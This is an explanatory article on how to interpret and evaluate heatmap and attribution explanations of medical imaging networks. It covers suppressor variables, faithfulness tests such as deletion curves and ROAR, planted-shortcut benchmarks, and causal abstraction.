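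The conversion requires data as well as weights, because the weights alone do not show how the channels vary together. It assumes that the signal appears linearly in the channels and that everything else in them is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. Under these assumptions the pattern is unique, but its usefulness depends on the signal the model extracted. If a model had learned to detect a hospital's marker, the pattern would show where the marker appears.

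A pattern can also highlight a channel that the model ignores. A third sensor that records the disease signal perfectly but has a weight of 0 would still have an entry of 1 in the pattern, because it rises and falls with ŝ. That entry would help a doctor looking for the disease but mislead an engineer checking which channels the model uses. Weights and patterns agree, up to scale, if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but neighbouring pixels in a scan are almost always correlated.

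### How heatmap methods treat suppressors

For the rule x1 − x2, the plain gradient is (1, −1) for every patient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the sick patient above attributions of 4 and −3. The 2021 benchmark *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) both found that popular methods assign importance to suppressors even when the model is linear.

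*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an explanation then highlights age. The explanation is faithful in that the model does use age, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. Deleting age makes the predictions worse, so tests that delete a feature and measure how much performance drops don't catch the problem.

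*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In its simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is 133 for both a healthy patient who ate 120 units of carbohydrate and a diabetic patient who ate 20. For a given reading, a patient who ate more carbohydrates is therefore less likely to have diabetes, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates make eating them appear to lower the risk.

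Comparing each feature with the diagnosis separately would give breakfast no credit, because breakfast alone does not predict diabetes in the model, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. If a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, each independently present in half the population, neither variant alone changes the odds. Martin and Haufe calculate Shapley values as if someone had set the other features by intervention. A glucose reading set this way no longer depends on breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. The calculation requires a causal diagram of how the data arose, which in general neither the network nor its training data can supply.

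*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to deep networks. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one image, then uses similar training images to convert the linear model's weights into a pattern. On artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal usually beat the other methods, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes could move and rotate over correlated noise. On brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, its maps matched the lesions better than those of LIME, a widely used method that also fits local linear models. PatternLocal needs access to suitable training data and works best when scans are aligned with each other. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating its maps as "suggestive rather than definitive".

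Suppressors may not be the largest source of misplaced credit. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it was equally common in both classes.

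Clark and colleagues applied five heatmap methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. In all three groups, the methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average pixel when the watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had trained on the first or the second version explained only 2% to 3%. The maps would therefore hardly have helped anyone find the shortcut.

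The maps may have been right about some networks. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when it appeared, so it may have affected their scores. Networks trained on the second version may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting its brightness from the animal underneath. The images were everyday photographs with one kind of watermark, so the results might differ for a small metal tag on an X-ray.

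### Units with several meanings

Labelling a weight with what its unit detects works only if the unit detects one kind of thing. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a unit in a chest X-ray network responded to both collapsed lungs and an unrelated shadow, a large weight from it to the diagnosis would not show which one mattered.

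The usual explanation for units that are hard to interpret has been superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than units has to store several features in each unit. One response is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who also worked on *Visualizing Weights*, blames problems in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the same size and training data.

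Recent work on language models supports a similar conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual units gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates each unit and what the unit adds to the output. One unit responds to two unrelated subjects, the authorship of a certain Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

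Even if single units are readable, there may be too many to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within a family of models, larger ones needed more units, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. None of these studies examined a medical network, so they don't show how readable its units would be.

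### Rescaling layers

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so a developer can multiply everything entering a unit by c and divide the weights leaving it by c without changing the network's output. In the example network, h2 could become

h2 = ReLU(100L + 100M − 100)

y = h1 − h2/100

This network gives the same output as the original for every patient, but a picture of its first layer would show the connections into h2 as a hundred times stronger than those into h1. A rule that highlights only the largest weights would leave out h1. The signs of the weights do not change. Expanded weights do not change either, because the factors of 100 and 1/100 cancel.

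The units of measurement have a similar effect. If one hospital stores brightness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, the first-layer weights of equivalent networks would differ by a factor of 255.

### What needs an intervention

A picture of the weights can show which pattern a first-layer filter matches, whether one unit directly excites or inhibits another, and which units have no direct connection. It can't show how much a unit matters for a particular patient, because that requires running the network on that patient and changing the unit. In the original example network, h1 and h2 have weights of 1 and −1 to the output, so they look equally important. But setting h2 to zero changes nothing for a patient with only a lesion, because h2 is already zero. For a patient with a lesion and a marker, setting h2 to zero raises the output from 1 to 2.

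Observing when a unit is active does not replace intervening on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off individual features in language models and tested two ways of predicting the effect. When the output changed, predictions based on how a feature's activation varied with the output got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which measures the effect of a small intervention, were right in 91% to 97%.

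Changing the network's input can also have a different effect from changing the patient's condition. Under the rule x1 − x2, raising the number stored for x2 by 1 lowers the disease score by 1. If the patient's heartbeat becomes stronger, x1 and x2 rise by the same amount and the score stays the same.

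## Faithful and plausible explanations, and how to test the difference

Doctors and developers usually judge a heatmap by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this can measure only plausibility, not faithfulness, which they describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Nobody can judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with an expert's markings doesn't measure faithfulness either. The markings show where the disease is, but a faithful explanation must also reflect the model's reasoning when its prediction is wrong or based on something other than the disease.

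### What it means to be faithful

A network does arithmetic, so it is not obvious what its "reasoning" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, but they found that existing tests relied on three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
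3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

They leave open whether the assumptions are true, and the example network gives some reasons to doubt them. A different network, y = L + ReLU(M − 2L), gives the same output as the original for all four possible patients. The first assumption implies that the two networks use the same reasoning, so a faithful method should explain them identically. But for a patient with both a lesion and a marker, the plain gradients for L and M are 0 and 0 in the original network and 1 and 0 in the new one. Either the gradient is unfaithful or the assumption is wrong. The assumption may be wrong, since the new network uses the marker only when there is no lesion. The third assumption fails for the same patient, because the marker's contribution depends on whether there is a lesion.

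*Evaluating Explainability* tests something close to the second assumption, which it calls consistency. On synthetic mammograms, the heatmaps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. The maps may have been unreliable, or the network may have reached the same answers from different evidence.

Poolpol and colleagues define a faithful heatmap more directly, as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Influence still has to be defined relative to a particular change to the region, and the choice of change greatly affects the results.

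### Four combinations

The example network provides a case of each combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The scan has only a lesion, and the map highlights the lesion | The scan has only a marker, and the map highlights the marker |
| Unfaithful | The scan has only a marker, and the map highlights a harmless shadow in the lung | The scan has only a lesion, and the map highlights an empty corner |

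The faithful map looks wrong because the network wrongly relies on the marker. *Evaluating Explainability*, written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a similar map that highlights patient information in the background of a scan. This map would score badly against an outline of the tumour, yet it would correctly show how a flawed classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones.

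A plausible but unfaithful map may be the most dangerous of the four. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. Similarly, a radiologist who saw the shadow highlighted could take the map as a second opinion on the shadow, when the network had detected only the marker.

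*Evaluating Explainability* recommends checking plausibility before faithfulness, and testing a method with doctors only if it passes both. This saves doctors' time, but a developer who followed the order strictly could discard the map of the marker without finding out that it was correct.

### Localisation scores

The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), is a simple measure of plausibility. A map scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside the region a person has marked, and a miss otherwise. The final score is hits / (hits + misses). Other localisation scores use the whole map. Relevance mass accuracy, for example, is the share of total importance that falls inside the marked region.

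A high score shows that the map points to the right place, which is useful for finding lesions, but not that the network used them. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road underneath it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would score lower because the road is outside the box around the car.

The scores also depend on the size of the region. A random pixel hits a tumour 5% of the time if the tumour covers 5% of the scan, and 40% of the time if it covers 40%. Healthy scans are even harder to score. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) notes that it is difficult to define a correct explanation for the class "healthy", since no single region of a scan shows that a patient is well.

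### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap would look the same whatever the network had learned, it cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, working from the output back towards the input, and measured how much the maps changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a CT scan's map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

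Maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps made with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed in the first test, even when every layer was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that does not use the network. People may find such maps convincing because the outline of an organ or a bird is a sensible thing to highlight.

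After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map. But when they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether the method seemed to pass the test therefore depended partly on whether they compared absolute or signed values.

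Passing a randomization test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that fresh random noise would pass almost perfectly. They proved that the expected magnitude of SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, is smallest when the two maps are uncorrelated. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient therefore have an advantage in this test.

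A faithful map should also stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised. Suppose the early layers discard everything outside the lungs. Randomising the later layers cannot bring this information back, so a faithful map would be blank outside the lungs before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network and found that its new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. When they hid parts of images instead, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below both in the randomisation test.

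The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed. Weight randomisation can show that a method's maps don't depend on the network in a given setting, but it is a poor way to rank the other methods.

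### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed measuring faithfulness by changing the image. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from most to least important and records the network's probability for the chosen class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. If the map found the pixels the network relies on, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

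Suppose a network gives a scan of four patches a 0.9 probability of disease. Removing patch A lowers the probability to 0.1, and removing the other patches has no effect. If a map ranks A first, removing the patches in ranked order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under this curve is the deletion score, which is 0.2 here and would be 0.8 if the map ranked A last. The average over all possible orders is 0.5, so a score of 0.45 would be little better than guessing. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for a random order on the same network.

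Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. They concluded that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in their tables it had the worse deletion score on both kinds of image for two of the four networks. With a network called Swin, for example, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 on blood cells and rollout scored 0.60, where lower is better. They also called DINO, the network with the best Grad-CAM scores, the easiest to explain. However, they did not report scores for deleting pixels in a random order, and DINO's probabilities may have fallen faster when any pixels were missing.

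Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking get the same score even if one is nearly uniform and the other has a single bright spot. The tests also work poorly when evidence is redundant. For the patient with a lesion and a marker, the output falls only when both are removed, so ranking either one first gives the same area under the curve, and the test cannot show which map is better.

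*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the deletion test favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours spread-out ones. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts with an image unlike any real one.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognized that whatever replaces the removed pixels could mislead the network. If an oval region is added to a plain grey canvas, its sharp edges may lead the network to classify it as a balloon. To avoid such edges, they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

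### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in a medical network. They used 1,022 MRI samples from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The scores below are from the test samples. A vision transformer processed each slice, and a second transformer combined the slices into a diagnosis. The network was right 57% of the time, with an AUC of 0.81 for malignant cases.

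They tested seven methods: attention from the last layer, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR. The last three combine attention with gradients. For each map, they removed patches from the scan in steps of 5%, using four techniques. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, either "black", "white" or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the brightness unchanged but prevented other patches from using information from the removed patch inside the transformer.

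These are the deletion scores for most of the methods that target one diagnosis, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
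| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely different from 0.355 for a random order, and the confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. This gap was about twenty times as large, and the confidence intervals were far apart.

Grad-CAM's score barely changed between the two, and almost all of the difference came from the random order. The program had rescaled the scans to an average brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "black" was −10, darker than anything in the test scans. A patch that dark adds something unlike the network's training data more than it removes information. The network's confidence then collapses whichever patches the program replaces, so a good map can score little better than a random order. Using the darkest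 real value in each scan instead widened the gap between the random order and Grad-CAM from 0.008 to 0.153.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. Clear separation alone does not prove that the ranking is right, and attention masking works only on transformers. But black masking is hard to defend as a way to judge the maps, because its result depends on a brightness that no scan contains.

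The order of the best two methods also changed from test to test. Grad-CAM had the better insertion score under attention masking (0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout), but gradient attention rollout had the better deletion score over the first 30% of removal steps (0.110 against 0.117). Both differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. Averaging the maps over all three diagnoses had a much larger effect, raising Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. For GMAR, the paper gives two different scores under attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445, without explaining why.

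A reader would not have predicted these scores by looking at the maps. In the paper's malignant example, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although the methods' average scores were far apart. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had nearly equal average scores but produced noticeably different maps in a case with no lesion.

The study covers one task and one network of moderate accuracy, so its ranking may not apply elsewhere. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found almost the reverse in a vision transformer that inspects industrial products. On the deletion test, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order (0.480), while ordinary attention rollout scored 0.221. On another set of inspection images, RISE did better than both methods.

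### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the replacement problem with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that the network can adapt to the missing pixels. The better the method, the faster the new network's accuracy should fall as more pixels are replaced. They trained five networks for each setting because results vary between training runs.

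On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, their network had an accuracy of 76.68%. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, but a network retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network had failed because the altered images were so unlike those it was trained on.

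They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

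In the tests on photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order and often did worse. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

However, ROAR has a serious limitation, because the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Suppose that every sick patient at a hospital has both a lesion and a marker, and that a network has learned to use only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker. ROAR removes the marker and trains a new network, which learns to use the lesion instead. Accuracy does not fall, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone. They suggest looking for a sudden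 fall in accuracy as the program removes more pixels, but that would not show which redundant features the original network had used.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that the outline of the removed area leaks information. If a map picks out a bird so precisely that the gap is bird-shaped, a retrained network could recognise the bird from the gap. The paper's alternative, ROAD, is designed to reduce this leak and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

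In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo showed that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. They blurred existing maps without using the image or the network, so the blurring could not have added information about the network. ROAR scores still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and ROAD scores in 78. Another filter, which spreads each bright pixel over its neighbours, improved ROAR scores in 74 comparisons and ROAD scores in 76.

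A likely reason is that removing a solid block destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each bird photograph, using no information about the network. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of the gaps.

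### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Developers can also change a network's training to improve its heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied one such method on brain MRI. They used 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained two versions of the same convolutional network and tested them with five-fold cross-validation, keeping each patient's slices in the same fold.

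One version had ordinary training. The other had an extra term in its loss function that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for following changes to the image, so that if the program flipped a scan, the map should flip too. The maps' overlap with tumours increased, even though the training did not use the tumour outlines and the loss function did not reward overlap.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
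|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF is a deletion test that removes whole regions instead of single pixels. The maps located the tumours better on both localisation scores, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The results for individual tumour types were just as inconsistent. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41 (lower is better), but the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

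The extra term rewards a geometric property of the map, but a map can move with the image and still highlight a shortcut every time. Similarly, training that directly rewards overlap with lesions could teach a network to produce a map that covers the lesion without making its prediction depend on the lesion any more than before.

Networks could plausibly use shortcuts in this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside it, with clues such as which slice someone had chosen to represent the patient. Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The study does not establish whether the networks used the surrounding anatomy, but if they did, maps that covered the tumour more neatly would be less faithful.

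The results don't show that faithfulness stayed the same, either. The insertion and deletion scores varied between folds by about as much as they differed between networks, and the experiment used only one random seed. Deletion scores also depend on how easily each network loses confidence, and a random deletion order for each network, used as a baseline, would have helped to separate this effect from the quality of the maps. The results do support Akter and colleagues' main point, that a gain in overlap of this size can occur without a clear gain in faithfulness.

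### The missing ground truth

Hooker and colleagues raise a basic objection to testing explanations: if researchers knew which pixels mattered to a network, they would not need a method to estimate this. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation of a real image "fundamentally ill-defined", because the network may rely on cues that nobody has thought of. Without a known correct answer, a bad score could come from a flaw in the map or in the test.

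One reply is to make images in which only one thing can explain the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that a network can identify the shape only by looking at it. For medicine, Gjølbye and colleagues used a benchmark built from brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. A program added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, and the network had to classify their shapes as regular or irregular. The program recorded every altered pixel, so the lesion outlines are exact, unlike an expert's markings of a real tumour.

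*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Artificial lesions provide only the first kind. All the lesions in a slice have the same kind of shape, so a network could classify the slice from just one of them. In a slice with five lesions, a faithful map would then highlight only that one and lose points for missing the other four.

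Researchers can close this gap by building the network by hand as well. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each of its artificial data tables with a handmade model whose workings are fully known, because different models can predict the same data equally well for different reasons. The example network is also handmade and fully known, but the methods described earlier give its marker 0, 0.5 or 1, each correct for a different question. Researchers can therefore use their full knowledge of a network to check a map only after specifying the question it should answer.

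Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, try to derive a substitute for ground truth from the faithfulness tests themselves. They write ten faithfulness scores, including deletion and insertion, in a common form and prove that a map would be best on all ten if its pixel scores tracked the effects of removing any set of pixels as closely as possible. The proof assumes that such a map exists and that the method of removing pixels is already chosen. The best map for black masking could therefore differ from the best map for attention masking, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two methods.

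Planting shortcuts is the most convincing way to test explanations of medical networks, because it works with real scans and trained networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for text in three steps: insert a known shortcut into the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. The second step is essential and does not require a heatmap.

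In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) designed such a test for chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They added small patches to some images and retrained the network to give a chosen label whenever a patch was present. Some patches were always the same and others varied, to imitate the artefacts found in real scans. A heatmap method should then highlight the patch. An automatic test was worth having because only eight of the 55 earlier uses of explanation methods in COVID-19 imaging that they reviewed included any evaluation by human experts.

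A planted shortcut can also vary in strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images, and trained a separate network at each of eleven shares from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks relied more on the block and less on the real image content. A good explanation method should assign steadily less importance to the real content, so the test can detect a method that responds only to extreme cases.

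A coloured block is easier to highlight than a faint difference between two scanners, so a method that finds the block may still miss the difference. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that misses a shortcut the network demonstrably uses shouldn't be trusted to rule out similar shortcuts in that network.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation simplifies the computation, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, and deciding whether it is faithful enough for the purpose. For example, a hospital might establish that a method can detect when its pneumonia network relies on metal tags of a certain size, even if the method is unreliable for small tumours.

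## What makes a diagram of a network causal

In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A alone can change B. In many diagrams of networks, an arrow means something weaker, such as that two units tend to be active for the same patients. Such a diagram does not show how changing one unit's activity would affect the diagnosis.

### Variables, rules and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables, the values each one can take, and a rule for each variable that calculates it from the others. The rules determine the arrows in the model's causal diagram. There is an arrow from A to B if changing A alone can change the result of B's rule. The example network is already a structural causal model, with the variables L, M, h1, h2 and y.

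An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, the intervention usually written do(h2 = 1) replaces the rule h2 = ReLU(L + M − 1) with h2 = 1. This removes the arrows into h2 but keeps the arrow from h2 to y.

Setting a variable is different from observing it. Without intervention, every patient with h2 = 1 has both a lesion and a marker, and an output of 1. But setting h2 to 1 in a patient with neither, written do(h2 = 1), gives y = 0 − 1 = −1.

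Mediation analysis separates an effect into indirect and direct parts. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure (an indirect effect) and partly in some other way (its direct effect). To calculate an indirect effect in a network, a program keeps the input the same and sets the mediator, a unit between the input and the output, to the activation it would have had with a different input. To calculate the direct effect, it changes the input and keeps the mediator at its old activation.

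A patient with a marker and no lesion has h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. Adding a lesion raises h1 to 2 and h2 to 1 but leaves y at 1, so the lesion's total effect is 0. Its indirect effect through h1 is +1, because changing only h1 gives y = 2 − 0 = 2. Its direct effect, which here means its effect by any route that avoids h1, is −1, because keeping h1 at 1 gives y = 1 − 1 = 0. Occlusion gave the lesion a score of 0 when the marker was present because these two effects cancel.

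Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total. If a lesion switched on two units and the output were 1 only when both were on, the effect through either unit alone would be 0, but the total effect would be 1.

### Three diagrams that people confuse

The first diagram shows every unit and connection in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper on the statistics of explanations, treats a network and its usual inputs as a structural causal model whose variables are the activations. The full diagram is correct by construction, but a network with millions of weights makes it too large to read.

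The second is a decision diagram, a simplified account of how the network reaches its output. For example, "The output is 1 if there is a lesion or a marker" can be drawn as a decision diagram with two arrows. Concept graphs are also decision diagrams, since their boxes stand for properties a person can name.

The third is a disease diagram, which shows how an illness and the patient's circumstances produce what appears on the scan. Suppose technicians at the first hospital put a metal tag only on scans they take at the bedside, and only sick patients are too weak to walk to the X-ray department. The disease then causes both the lesion and the bedside scan, which leads to the tag.

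| Diagram | Arrows in the example | How to check an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring | L → h1, L → h2, M → h1, M → h2, h1 → y, h2 → y | Read the network's file |
| Decision diagram | L → y, M → y | Change the scan or the activations and run the network again |
| Disease diagram | Disease → L, disease → bedside scan → M | Study patients |

The decision diagram correctly describes the example network, where adding a tag to a healthy patient's scan changes the output from 0 to 1. But because the output y is labelled "disease", a reader who forgets that it is only a score could take the arrow from M to y to mean that tags make people ill. Even the arrow from L to y would be backwards as a description of the patient, because the disease produces the lesion, and painting a lesion onto the scan changes only the score.

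Carloni notes that real medical networks also learn shortcuts. A correct decision diagram has to include them, so it will contain arrows that a doctor should not take as medical fact. Correcting the diagram to match medical textbooks would also be a mistake. Without the arrow from M, the example diagram would look better to a radiologist but would no longer describe the network.

### Why experiments can test a decision diagram

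The case for explaining networks with causal diagrams has four premises:

1. The network's file contains every operation it performs.
2. Anyone with the file can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network.
3. The difference between the two runs is exactly what that change causes for that input, because nothing else has changed.
4. A decision diagram implies what should happen when particular activations change.

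If all four are true, an experiment can prove a decision diagram wrong.

The second and third premises have no equivalent in medicine. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug cured a patient cannot see what would have happened to the same patient without it, and has to compare groups that may differ in unrecorded ways. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which hidden causes are not a problem. This is true for a developer but not for a hospital that buys a product without access to its internals. The third premise also covers only one input at a time, so a claim about all patients still depends on a sample.

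The fourth premise is the difficult one. The description "The output is 1 if there is a lesion or a marker" does not include h1 or h2, so readers cannot infer from it what happens when h1 changes until someone states which units correspond to which part of the diagram. A simplification also omits details by definition, and some of them may matter. The low-level causes are already known, as Geiger and colleagues point out, but it is hard to find a true account that people can understand.

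### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly simplifies a detailed one. An alignment connects the two models by assigning each variable of the simple model a group of units in the detailed one and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. The groups cannot overlap, and some units can be left out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) still uses this definition, which it credits to Beckers and Halpern (2019).

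The simple model S is an abstraction of the network N if

τ(Run(N after intervention i)) = Run(S after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. Here τ translates activations into values of the simple model's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the simple model. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the simple model.

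Geiger and colleagues test an alignment with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of one group of units. They then run it on a different input, the base, replacing that group's activations with the recorded ones. Finally, they make the matching change in the simple model and compare its output with the network's.

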